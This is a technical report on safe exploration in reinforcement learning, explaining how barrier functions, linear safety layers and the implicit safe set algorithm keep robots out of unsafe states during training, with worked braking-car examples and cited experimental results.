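# Zero-violation safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning without an analytic model

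## The problem: learning without ever entering an unsafe state

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that deals with harm done during learning. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At every time step an agent observes the state x of a system (for a robot, its position and speed), chooses an action u and receives a number, the reward; the system then moves to its next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 on later rewards. The agent starts without information about which actions yield high rewards, so it has to explore, that is, try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. A bad trial in a video game wastes a little time, but on a physical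 robot it can destroy the robot or injure someone nearby.

In zero-violation safe exploration, the strictest version of the problem, the agent must never enter an unsafe state, starting from the first training step. Control engineers can enforce this rule on a system if they can write down its equations of motion. But deep reinforcement learning is attractive largely for systems whose equations nobody can write down, and the standard tools don't work on those.

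The user defines which states are unsafe by supplying a function φ0 of the state. A state x is safe if φ0(x) ≤ 0 and unsafe otherwise. For collision avoidance, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use φ0 = d_min − d, where d is the distance between the robot and the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance the user tolerates. With several obstacles, they take the largest of these values. The agent therefore knows which states are unsafe, but not which actions lead to them.

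### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint holds at every step of every trajectory: φ0(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t. A soft constraint limits only an average. Most of the literature on safe reinforcement learning works with soft constraints, in a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. Each state carries a cost c(x) ≥ 0, for instance 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the policy π must satisfy

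J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(x_t) ] ≤ d,

where the expectation runs over the trajectories that π produces and d is a budget. This makes sense for wear and tear or for energy use. It makes less sense for collisions. Leave the discount aside and set d = 0.01: a policy that enters an unsafe state once in every hundred episodes meets the limit, and so does a policy that spends a hundred steps in the unsafe region in one episode out of ten thousand. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to the framework on this ground, since it tolerates rare catastrophes on single trajectories as long as the average stays low.

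Some formulations fall between limiting the expected cost and forbidding every violation. One bounds the probability that a trajectory ever becomes unsafe, which can be enforced through a limit on expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to a safe one over the T+1 steps of an episode. Without discounting, an expected total of at most zero means that the expected number of unsafe visits is at most δ, and the probability of one or more visits cannot exceed that number. The converse fails because a policy that rarely becomes unsafe may stay unsafe for many steps when it does, which can push the expected number of visits above δ. Another formulation requires the cumulative cost to stay below a threshold with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024)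 lists this separately from the expected-cost version. It removes the averaging over trajectories, but a positive threshold still permits some cost within each one.

Setting d = 0 would solve this in principle. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) notes that costs are never negative, so an expected total of exactly zero rules out unsafe visits with probability 1. But the limit applies only to the final solution, and the algorithm approaches that solution through a long series of policies that may violate it. The algorithm also has to estimate J_c from trajectories it has already run, and the estimate can miss rare failures. A policy that crashes in one episode out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a crash, which would give an estimate of zero. If the agent learns about danger only from the cost signal, it gets no warning before its first violation.

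Wagner and colleagues trained ten established algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, for 20 million steps each, with the limit on safety violations set to zero. In Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach a target among hazards, the share of episodes without any violation at the end of training ranged from 15% to 88%, depending on the algorithm. The algorithm that reached 88% earned a negative average reward, while their own method reached 68% with a positive one. These figures cover only the trained policies. Wagner and colleagues leave violations during training out of scope by assuming that training happens where accidents do no damage.

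### Three claims under one name

A claim of "zero violation" needs to specify the period it covers. It may mean that no unsafe state occurs during training, from the first step on and under any policy the agent tries. It may also mean that none occurs after the policy converges, whatever happened earlier, or that none occurs once the finished controller is deployed.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for constraints that must hold at every step, formally distinguishes safety during training from safety after convergence. If π_1, π_2, …, π_n are the policies that an algorithm passes through, safety after convergence requires only π_n to satisfy the constraint, whereas safety during training requires all n policies to satisfy it. Methods that aim only for safety after convergence can explore freely and rely on penalties alone. Methods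 that guarantee safety during training need either substantial prior knowledge of the system or a safe initial policy from which to expand cautiously, and they tend to be more conservative.

Deployment adds two further conditions. First, if a safeguard (a component between the policy and the system that replaces unsafe actions) corrected the agent's choices throughout training, it must stay in place for the guarantee to hold, because the policy may never have learned to avoid danger by itself. Oh and colleagues therefore prove their result for the policy and safeguard together, with the same safeguard in training and in use. Second, if training took place in a simulator, a count of zero violations carries over to the real machine only as far as the simulator is accurate.

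Titles and metrics often don't make clear which of these claims is meant. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, but in one of its settings the algorithm starts with an estimation phase whose policies may be unsafe, and violation is zero only after that phase. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) measures violation throughout training, but relative to a cost budget, so an algorithm can score zero and still enter many unsafe states. Its results also show how much violation during training an end result can hide. P3O, which adds a cost penalty to the training objective, had the highest mean learning efficiency of the methods compared, but also the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. On a task with a running humanoid, it went over budget by more than the budget itself on average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*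 (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy executed during learning meets its constraint, but the constraint is on expected cost, so single trajectories may exceed the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, requiring every policy executed in training, not just the final one, to meet the harmlessness constraints.

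### Why a safe state is not enough

A hard constraint that applies from the first step cannot be enforced just by looking one step ahead and rejecting any action whose next state is unsafe, as the example of a car shows.

The car drives straight at a wall. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the action is its acceleration a, which cannot go below −b, full braking, with b = 5 m/s². The user wants two metres of clearance, so φ0 = 2 − d. At 20 m/s the car needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 32 metres from the wall, φ0 = −30 and the state is safe by the user's definition, but even with full braking the car will cross the two-metre line at 10 m/s. A safeguard that checks the next state every tenth of a second allows every action at first, because the car will be about 30 metres from the wall at the next step whatever it does. The safeguard keeps allowing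 every action until the car is close to the line, where it rejects them all.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022), which introduced the method CRABS, defines a state as viable if some policy, started there, never reaches an unsafe state. A state that is safe but not viable is irrecoverable. For the car, the viable states are those with d − 2 ≥ v²/(2b). A safeguard must keep the system in viable states, which is a stricter requirement than keeping it in safe ones.

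The user's φ0 does not contain this boundary, which depends on b, a property of the car and the road. If a wet surface lowers b to 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 metres to about 67, and some states that were viable become irrecoverable, although φ0 has not changed. Without a model that gives b, the agent cannot compute the boundary.

### Invariant sets and the functions that describe them

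A set of states is forward invariant if the system, once inside, never leaves it. Most of the theory is about finding such a set within the safe set and describing it with a single function φ, where φ(x) ≤ 0 inside the invariant set. Sign conventions differ. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses h(x) ≥ 0 for the states the system should stay in, as do Luo and Ma, while *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses h(x) ≤ 0. This report uses φ(x) ≤ 0, so a barrier h in the h ≥ 0 convention becomes φ = −h.

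Three names for φ recur, and they differ in what they presuppose.

- A barrier certificate belongs to a system without free inputs, such as a robot under one fixed policy. The set {φ ≤ 0} contains no unsafe state, and whenever φ(x) ≤ 0 holds, it also holds at the next state.
- A control barrier function belongs to a system whose action is still open. At every relevant state, some available action keeps the system inside {φ ≤ 0}. The function certifies no particular policy; it is a means of choosing actions.
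- A safety index is the form that φ takes in a family of methods called safe set algorithms. Its designer starts from φ0 and adds terms in the rates of change of φ0, so that approaching an obstacle fast counts as dangerous even at a distance.

The set {φ ≤ 0} defined by a safety index φ may contain unsafe states, such as one where a robot is too close to an obstacle but retreating quickly. Zhao and colleagues, whose algorithm uses such an index for mobile robots, therefore prove invariance for the set of states that satisfy both φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0. They also want finite-time convergence, meaning that a system that starts outside this set should enter it within a bounded number of steps.

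The underlying mathematics dates to the 1940s, when, as Ames and colleagues recount, Nagumo showed that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant if and only if φ does not increase on that boundary. Barrier certificates appeared in the 2000s as a tool for verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and control barrier functions extended them to systems with inputs. The modern version imposes a condition on the whole set, not only its boundary. In its simplest form, it requires an action with φ̇ ≤ −λφ, where φ̇ is the rate of change of φ and λ is a positive constant. This lets φ rise quickly deep inside the set, where it is strongly negative, but hardly at all near the boundary.

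As long as the car drives forward, we can use φ = v²/(2b) − (d − 2), the stopping distance minus the remaining distance. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, φ ≤ 0 implies d ≥ 2, so the set φ ≤ 0 contains no unsafe state. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the remaining distance, so φ stays constant. There is therefore always an action that keeps the car in the set, which makes φ a control barrier function.

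A system that starts in an invariant set of safe states stays safe forever, by induction. Let S be a set of states such that (1) the initial state x_0 is in S, (2) no state in S is unsafe, and (3) every action the system executes from a state in S leads to a state in S. By (1), x_0 is in S. If x_t is in S, then by (3) so is x_{t+1}. Hence x_t is in S for every t, and by (2), φ0(x_t) ≤ 0 for every t.

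This proof does not depend on the quality of the policy. The policy may be random, and its weights may change between steps, because the argument concerns only the actions actually executed. This makes it possible to guarantee safety during training, which the constrained framework cannot do because it constrains only averages. The difficulty lies in meeting the third condition, which requires ensuring, before each action is executed, that the next state will still lie in S.

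### The safeguard when the equations are known

With the equations in hand this is routine. The learning policy proposes a nominal action u^r. The safeguard replaces it by the nearest action under which φ behaves:

minimise ‖u − u^r‖² over the available actions u, subject to φ̇ ≤ −η(φ).

The function η sets how strict the condition is. Control barrier functions commonly use η(φ) = λφ. Safe set algorithms make η a positive constant when φ ≥ 0 and drop the condition when φ < 0, so they intervene only at or beyond the boundary. If the nominal action already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged.

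How hard the minimisation is depends on how the action enters the dynamics. Many mechanical systems are control-affine, which means that their equations have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u: the action may have a different effect in each state, but at any given state its effect is linear. By the chain rule,

φ̇ = ∇φ(x)·f(x) + ∇φ(x)·g(x)u.

At the current state, the first term is a fixed number and the second is linear in u, so the condition on φ̇ allows only the actions on one side of a plane. Finding the allowed action nearest to u^r is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle fast enough to run at every control step. With a single condition and no limits on the action, the solution has a closed formula, as Ames and colleagues note. If the condition is c·u ≤ e and u^r violates it, the solution is u^r − ((c·u^r − e)/‖c‖²) c,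 the perpendicular projection of u^r onto the plane.

For the car, φ̇ = v(a + b)/b, so with λ = 1 per second the condition becomes a ≤ −b − bφ/v. At 20 m/s and 102 metres from the wall, φ = −60 and the bound is +10 m/s², so the safeguard allows a policy to accelerate at 2 m/s². At the same speed and 52 metres, φ = −10 and the bound is −2.5 m/s², so the safeguard replaces that acceleration with moderate braking. At 42 metres, only full braking satisfies the condition.

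The gradient ∇φ is known because the designer wrote φ down. But f and g are the equations of the system, and without them the safeguard cannot compute where the plane lies. Actions are also bounded, so the half-space may contain none that the motors can deliver. The designer must therefore choose φ so that an admissible action always exists, which also relies on knowledge of the dynamics. Oh and colleagues describe an ideal safeguard as one that changes an action if and only if that action could take the system out of the largest set in which it can be kept safe. Any φ with a smaller level set will also forbid some harmless actions.

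Digital controllers hold each action for a full time step, so the condition has a discrete version. Let F(x, u) be the state that follows x under action u. Zhao and colleagues then require

φ(F(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

If the system starts where φ ≤ 0, it stays there. If it starts outside that region, φ falls by at least η per step until it reaches zero. For a general F, the actions that satisfy this condition need not form a half-space or even a connected region, so finding one is no longer a quadratic program. However, checking an action requires only one evaluation of F, not a formula for it.

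### Four meanings of "without a model"

Whether that value is available in advance depends on what "without a model" means. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the stated assumptions range from full equations, through black-box simulators and perfectly learned models, to bounds on how fast the dynamics can vary. A reader cannot tell from the label "model-free" which of these a method relies on.

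Even when a system's equations are unknown, a safeguard may be able to query a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action. One example is a digital twin, a detailed simulator of one particular machine. The implicit safe set algorithm is model-free in this sense. A safeguard can test any number of hypothetical actions in the simulator and execute only one that passes the safety check. Access to such a simulator is a strong assumption. An agent that trains inside an exact simulator could crash there without harm, so the safety guarantee matters most when the agent trains on the real machine and consults the simulator alongside. Zhao and colleagues also allow a neural network to replace the simulator, but the guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy.

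The agent fits its own model to the transitions it has seen. Because this model has errors, Luo and Ma require it to be calibrated, meaning that it predicts a set of next states guaranteed to contain the true one. They then test φ on the worst state in that set. The method therefore assumes correct error bounds instead of known dynamics. Luo and Ma say they do not offer an end-to-end formal guarantee, because uncertainty estimates for neural networks are hard to certify.

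**Partial structural knowledge** means that the engineer knows the form of the equations or a limit on their behaviour. A Lipschitz bound, for instance, limits how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes slightly, so one observation constrains what can happen nearby. RL-CBF starts from a rough control-affine model and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own error, to learn the remainder. Zhao and colleagues observe in their survey that the method's guarantee then depends on both the affine form and the calibration of those error estimates.

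In ordinary reinforcement learning, "model-free" means that the agent has only **recorded transitions**, which are triples of state, action and next state from its own past. Kushwaha and Biron point out that a discrete barrier condition such as φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)φ(x_t), with η between 0 and 1, can be evaluated on such data without derivatives. This is useful for training a barrier function, but the evaluation comes after the action. According to Luo and Ma, algorithms that learn what is dangerous from observed costs cannot achieve zero violations in training, because they need unsafe trajectories to learn from. In their experiments, such algorithms went through at least 80 unsafe trajectories on an inverted pendulum, a system with two state variables. Their own method assumes no prior knowledge of the dynamics, but it starts from a policy that is already safe, though nearly useless for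 the task.

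## The linear safety layer: correcting each action with a learned formula

A safeguard can work without a system's full equations if it can predict how the next action will change the quantities that must stay within limits. An early line of work tried to learn only this prediction. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) had in mind industrial plants, such as the cooling system of a data centre, where sensors report temperatures and pressures that the operator must keep below set thresholds. Such plants have logs of past operation, but nobody can state the rule by which the human operators chose their actions. Dalal and colleagues therefore fitted a simple model using only single transitions from the logs (state, action, next state). They then placed a correction step, which they called a safety layer, between the policy and the system.

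*OptLayer* (2017) had already added such a step after a neural network. It uses an iterative solver to find the nearest permitted action, and Dalal and colleagues point out that an expert had to write its robot-arm constraints by hand. Their own layer learns the constraints and replaces the solver with a formula.

### Deriving the correction

Let c(x) be the measured quantity and C its limit, so that φ0 = c − C. The model of the next value is

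c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u,

where x′ is the state that follows x under action u. The vector g(x) has one entry for each component of the action, and each entry estimates how much c rises per unit of that component. (It is not the matrix g(x) of the control-affine equations.) A small neural network computes g(x) from the state. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded next values. The prediction may depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is always linear in the action.

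Given a nominal action u^r, the layer solves

minimise ½‖u − u^r‖² subject to c(x) + g(x)·u ≤ C.

If u^r violates the inequality, the nearest permitted action lies on the plane c + g·u = C, and the shortest way to a plane runs perpendicular to it, along g. The solution therefore has the form u = u^r − λg. Inserting this into the equation of the plane gives c + g·u^r − λ(g·g) = C, and hence

λ = max{0, (g·u^r + c − C)/(g·g)},

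where the maximum with zero covers the case in which no correction is necessary. This is the same perpendicular projection that a control barrier function with a single condition yields, with a learned g in place of one derived from the equations.

Suppose c = 0.8, C = 1, g = (0.5, 0) and the policy proposes (1, 0). The predicted next value is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which exceeds the limit by 0.3. Dividing this excess by g·g = 0.25 gives λ = 1.2, so the corrected action is (1, 0) − 1.2 · (0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0). The predicted next value is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which equals the limit.

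When there are several constraints, each has its own network and its own λ, and the layer applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is correct if at most one constraint is active, meaning that it forces a change of action. Dalal and colleagues defend this assumption for navigation, where one obstacle is usually closest, and suggest merging constraints that intersect, for example by modelling the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal. They prove that the formula solves the minimisation if some action satisfies all the inequalities. They don't prove that such an action exists or that the learned model is accurate, so their result doesn't establish forward invariance.

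### The original tasks and their training data

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, to keep it near a target that jumps every two seconds. In the other two, the agent fires a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends when the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

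To train g, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per task from random starting positions with uniformly random actions. The actions were unconstrained, and an episode ended only at the time limit or upon a violation, so collecting the data could cause violations by design. They liken the early ending to a plant in which a conservative controller takes over when an alarm goes off, and the operator can set the alarm well below the level where damage begins. On such a plant, collecting the data causes some interruptions. Without such a backup, the pre-training itself may break the rule of zero violations from the first step.

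Once reinforcement learning had begun, the agent with the safety layer had no evaluation episodes that ended in a violation at any point in training, across ten random seeds on each task. The same learning algorithm without the layer violated the limits often. So did a version whose reward included a penalty for coming close to the boundary, at all six widths tested for the penalty zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target.

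When Dalal and colleagues held one random action throughout each episode of data collection, the learned model g predicted the recorded transitions better, but the safety layer protected less well. Low prediction error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that the layer will work.

### Momentum and the one-step horizon

When u = 0, the linear model predicts that c will not change. This is roughly right for the ball, which stops when the agent sets its velocity to zero, but not for a spaceship, which keeps drifting when its thrusters are off.

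The car from the previous section shows the consequence. It drives towards the wall at 20 m/s with φ0 = 2 − d, and each time step lasts 0.1 seconds. If u is its acceleration, the next value is φ0 + 2 + 0.005u, where the 2 is the distance the car covers even without accelerating. The model has no term for this drift, so when it is fitted to random accelerations that average zero, it learns only g = 0.005. Three metres from the wall, φ0 is −1 and the model predicts about −1 for the next step, although the car will be a metre past the line by then. Adding the drift corrects the prediction, but the inequality then requires u ≤ −200 m/s², forty times what full braking delivers, because the formula contains no limits on the action.

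Dalal and colleagues compensate with a margin. They set C so that correction starts a tenth of the way in from the edge of the ball's region, and 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. For the car, a margin of ten metres would mean C = −10. Because g is so small, an excess of one metre over C already produces a command of −200 m/s², which the brakes limit to −5. In effect, the layer brakes fully as soon as the car is inside the margin. That is safe if the margin covers the stopping distance, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 2.5 metres at 5 m/s. A fixed margin must be large enough for the highest speed, so it keeps a slow car out of space it could safely use. The barrier function v²/(2b) − (d − 2) avoids this because it grows with speed. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be unattainable for systems in general, and claim it only for those in which adjusting one or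 a few actions is enough, given sufficient slack in C.

Outside those conditions, the layer did much worse. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it on six tasks with a cost of 1 for an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise. It made almost no difference to the trained policy on the task from the Safety Gym benchmark. For the other five tasks, the table gives the percentage of steps with a violation.

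| Task | Trained policy, no safeguard | Trained policy, safety layer | During training, no safeguard | During training, safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot under a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 62.6 | 8.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

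Zhang and colleagues blame these results on errors in the linear approximation and on a correction that ignores risks beyond the next step. Their test also differs from the original design in two ways. First, it uses a binary cost, whereas Dalal and colleagues assumed a smooth physical signal. Small changes in the action almost never change a binary cost, so g has little to learn from. Second, their toolkit trains g alongside the policy instead of beforehand, so the early part of training runs with a poor model. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) justifies training them together by distribution shift, since the learning policy may visit states that the logged data do not represent. The figures show how much the layer relies on good sensors and good logs, but they are little guide to how it would perform on a plant that has both.

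One remedy for the short horizon is to apply the same formula to a long-term cost. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) linearises an estimate of the expected total cost around the nominal action and projects the action as before, but the constraint is now soft. Zhang and colleagues propose training a policy with a penalty on a learned long-term cost and correcting its actions with a layer that takes up to 20 small gradient steps on that cost. On the five tasks in the table, the trained policy violated the constraint in fewer than 1% of steps, but 0.6% to 5.4% of training steps were still violations. On the speed-limit task, the correction without the training penalty left violations in 39% of steps.

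### Several constraints, and states with no permitted action

The assumption of a single active constraint fails when robots have to avoid each other. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) extended the layer to three simulated agents that cross a plane to their targets, with six collision constraints. They solved the quadratic program numerically, which allows any number of active constraints. Under normal conditions, no collisions occurred during training or testing.

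They then made the tasks harder, either by disturbing the agents after every step or by starting episodes in unsafe positions. In 56.7% of episodes with disturbances and 20.9% of those with unsafe starts, the program at some point had no solution, and the layer could not correct the proposed actions. To avoid this, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues added a slack variable ε_j ≥ 0 to the limit of each constraint, at a high price in the objective:

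minimise ‖u − u^r‖² + ρ Σ ε_j subject to c_j + g_j·u ≤ C_j + ε_j.

With a large enough ρ, the solution is the same as the strict program's if the strict program has one. Otherwise, the solver balances keeping the correction small against keeping the violation small. Over 8,000 training episodes with disturbances, the agents collided about 195,000 times without a safeguard, 112,000 times with the strict layer and 3,900 times with the relaxed one. With unsafe starts, the figures were 174,000, 27,000 and 4,000. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues report that the layer did not hurt the reward, which fits their results under disturbances. With unsafe starts, however, the average reward was −136 with the relaxed layer and −94 without any safeguard.

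The algorithm also adds exploration noise after the projection, so the executed action is not the one the layer checked. An argument by induction over executed actions therefore cannot show that such a system is safe, even if it happens to run without collisions.

Recent designs still need a fallback for when no action satisfies the constraints. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, places five linear constraints on a three-component torque. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, so it checks all 26 combinations of up to three and takes the best valid solution. If there is none, it executes the policy's uncorrected action within the motors' limits. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) uses slack variables instead. Neither fallback ensures that the robot stays safe. Zhao and colleagues object that the linear layer treats the safe actions as a half-space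 in every state, although in some states of a discrete-time system no safe action may exist.

### A barrier function with a partly known model

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, start with more knowledge and prove more. Their method, RL-CBF, assumes dynamics of the form

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + B(x_t)u_t + d(x_t).

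The engineer supplies f and B, and d stands for everything this rough model misses. Subtracting the model's prediction from each observed next state gives a measurement of d. A Gaussian process fitted to these measurements estimates the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of d at any state x.

The engineer also supplies a barrier function by hand. Cheng and colleagues restrict it to the affine form φ(x) = w·x + r. They require φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)φ(x_t), with η between 0 and 1, for every d within k standard deviations of the mean:

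w·(f + Bu + μ) + k|w|·σ + r ≤ (1 − η)φ(x_t) + ε.

Here |w| takes the absolute value of each entry of w, and ε ≥ 0 is again a slack variable, with a penalty weight as large as 10¹². A quadratic program again finds the smallest correction, but now includes the action limits.

If the program has a solution with ε = 0 at every state in the set φ ≤ 0, that set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on k. If the program needs slack, but never more than ε_max anywhere in the larger set φ ≤ ε_max/η, that larger set is forward invariant with the same probability. Cheng and colleagues give k = 2 as an example for 95% confidence. For a Gaussian process, this is the confidence at a single state, so a bound that has to hold at every state of a long run needs a larger k.

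In the experiments, a pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright, with a model that overstated both mass and length by 40%. In a second task, one car in a line of five had to keep two metres from its neighbours. With the safeguard, both systems stayed in their safe sets throughout training, but they left them repeatedly when the same learning algorithms ran without it. The theorem does not cover the pendulum result, because the wrong mass and length also make the assumed effect of a torque about 2.7 times too small. That error depends on the action, whereas d depends only on the state.

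This method predicts better than the linear layer because f accounts for momentum, and its safeguard becomes more cautious where data are scarce. A barrier function can also include speed, but an affine one then requires a large safety margin. For a car with speeds up to 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², a single affine barrier must be at least as strict as φ = 2 − d + 4v. With a factor below 4, φ would rise at top speed even under full braking. At 20 m/s, this barrier requires 80 metres of free road beyond the two-metre line, twice the stopping distance. Several affine functions together come closer to the true boundary. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that affine barriers can represent only obstacles with flat faces. They remove this restriction with a continuous-time condition, which the controller must check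 often enough for the guarantee to hold between steps.

Both versions assume a control-affine system, a known effect of the action and, most importantly, a valid barrier function. The factor 4 in the example comes from the braking power. On a wet road with braking of 3 m/s², it would have to be almost 7, and the Gaussian process does not adjust it. Cheng and colleagues call the given safe set a significant assumption and say that without a valid safe set, the system may reach states where it cannot remain safe. Emam and colleagues keep a slack variable for states where no action satisfies the condition. Kushwaha and Biron still list this, along with deadlock, as an open problem for barrier-based safeguards.

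## The implicit safe set algorithm: designing the safety index

RL-CBF requires the engineer to find a valid barrier function. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) gives a rule for constructing one, but only for mobile robots that must avoid collisions in a plane. In its implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA), the engineer writes down a safety index φ before training and sets its parameters from a few physical bounds, chiefly top speed and braking power. During training, whenever the nominal action would let φ rise too far, the safeguard searches for a nearby action that keeps φ down. The algorithm is called "implicit" because this search only queries black-box dynamics, such as a simulator. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, journal version December 2025) extends the method to controllers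 with a noticeable time step.

The safety index must leave at least one acceptable action in every state, because even a perfect search will fail where none exists. The design rule is meant to ensure this.

### Why distance alone fails

Zhao and colleagues treat the robot and each obstacle as circles, so d is the distance between their centres and d_min must be at least the sum of their radii. The robot's speed relative to the obstacle is v, which changes at rate a. The angle between the robot's direction of travel and the line to the obstacle is α, which changes at rate w. The distance changes at rate ḋ = −v cos α, which is negative while the robot approaches the obstacle.

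Suppose the safety index depends only on distance, φ = σ + d_min − d, where σ is a small margin. Its rate of change is φ̇ = v cos α, which contains neither a nor w. If the robot is approaching the obstacle, φ rises at that moment whatever action the robot takes, because an action changes the velocity first and the distance only later.

Zhao and colleagues illustrated this with a heat map. They picked a random state with φ > 0 and computed the change in φ over one step for every combination of driving and turning motor commands. With the distance-only index, φ rose for all of them, so the state had no safe action. With an index that also included the rate ḋ, some of the commands became safe. One state is weak evidence by itself, but the formula for φ̇ gives the same result for every approaching state, as long as the time step is too short for the velocity to change much.

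The index they use instead is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ.

The last term raises φ in proportion to the closing speed, with a weight k > 0. The exponent n changes how φ depends on distance, and σ > 0 is again a margin. With several obstacles, φ is the largest of the individual values, and all of them share the same parameters. Differentiating gives

φ̇ = −n d^(n−1) ḋ − k d̈, where d̈ = −a cos α + v w sin α.

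Now a and w appear, so the action can influence φ at once.

This form comes from the original safe set algorithm, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014 for systems with known equations. Their method adds derivatives of φ0 to the index until the action appears in φ̇. *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) writes the index as (1 + a₁s)(1 + a₂s)…(1 + a_m s)φ0, where s denotes the time derivative. A robot controlled through its acceleration needs one factor, which gives φ0 + a₁φ̇0. For φ0 = d_min − d, this is the index above with n = 1, k = a₁ and no margin.

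Liu and Tomizuka showed that if actions have no limits, some action always satisfies φ̇ ≤ 0 on the boundary φ = 0. A robot with infinitely strong brakes could use any positive k. Because real brakes have limited strength, the parameters must be chosen to suit that limit.

### What the rule assumes

The engineer must know bounds on the relative motion, with v between 0 and v_max, a between a_min and a_max, and w between w_min and w_max. The ranges of a and w include zero, and a_min is negative and represents full braking. In every state, each combination of a and w within these ranges must be achievable by some action within one control period. At most one obstacle may be critical at a time, meaning that its own index has reached zero. The continuous-time rule also treats the time step as negligible.

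Zhao and colleagues say these assumptions are easy to meet. According to them, most wheeled or tracked robots with independently driven wheels can achieve the required combinations without needing to move sideways.

Moving obstacles make the bounds harder to satisfy, because all the quantities are relative. If a robot has a top speed of 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², an obstacle that can also approach at 1 m/s raises v_max to 2 m/s. If the obstacle can accelerate towards the robot at 1 m/s², only 1 m/s² of relative braking remains. A robot already retreating at its top speed cannot retreat any faster, so a faster pursuer violates the assumption and no choice of k can fix this.

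The limit to one critical obstacle also matters most when obstacles move. Braking slows an agent's approach to every fixed obstacle ahead, but when two people close in on it from opposite sides, moving away from one brings it closer to the other.

### Deriving the rule from a head-on approach

For the continuous-time rule, Zhao and colleagues set η = 0. In every state with φ ≥ 0, the safeguard must then find an action with φ̇ ≤ 0. States with φ < 0 need no condition, since φ cannot jump past zero within a negligible time step. Written out, φ̇ ≤ 0 becomes

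n d^(n−1) v cos α + k a cos α − k v w sin α ≤ 0.

If the robot is at rest relative to the obstacle, a = 0 satisfies this. If it is moving away or sideways, so that cos α ≤ 0, it can keep its speed and angle (a = w = 0), because only the first term then remains and that term is not positive.

In the remaining case, the robot is approaching and cos α > 0. Dividing by k v cos α and rearranging gives

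−a/v + w tan α ≥ n d^(n−1)/k.

The left side is largest when the robot brakes fully (a = a_min) and turns away from the obstacle, which makes w tan α positive. The parameters must satisfy the inequality even in the least favourable state, so the derivation involves finding the worst distance, angle and speed.

The right side grows with d if n > 1, but only states with φ ≥ 0 count, and in those d^n ≤ σ + d_min^n + k v cos α. The worst distance is therefore the largest one this allows, at the outer edge of the region where φ ≥ 0, and not close to the obstacle. The worst angle is α = 0, a head-on approach. There tan α = 0, so steering contributes nothing, and the outer edge lies farthest out. The worst speed is v_max, because it makes the braking term −a_min/v smallest and also pushes the edge outwards. Inserting all three gives the design rule:

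n(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max.

Zhao and colleagues allow any positive n, but the derivation covers only n ≥ 1. When n is below 1, the term d^(n−1) grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the worst case no longer occurs at the outer edge.

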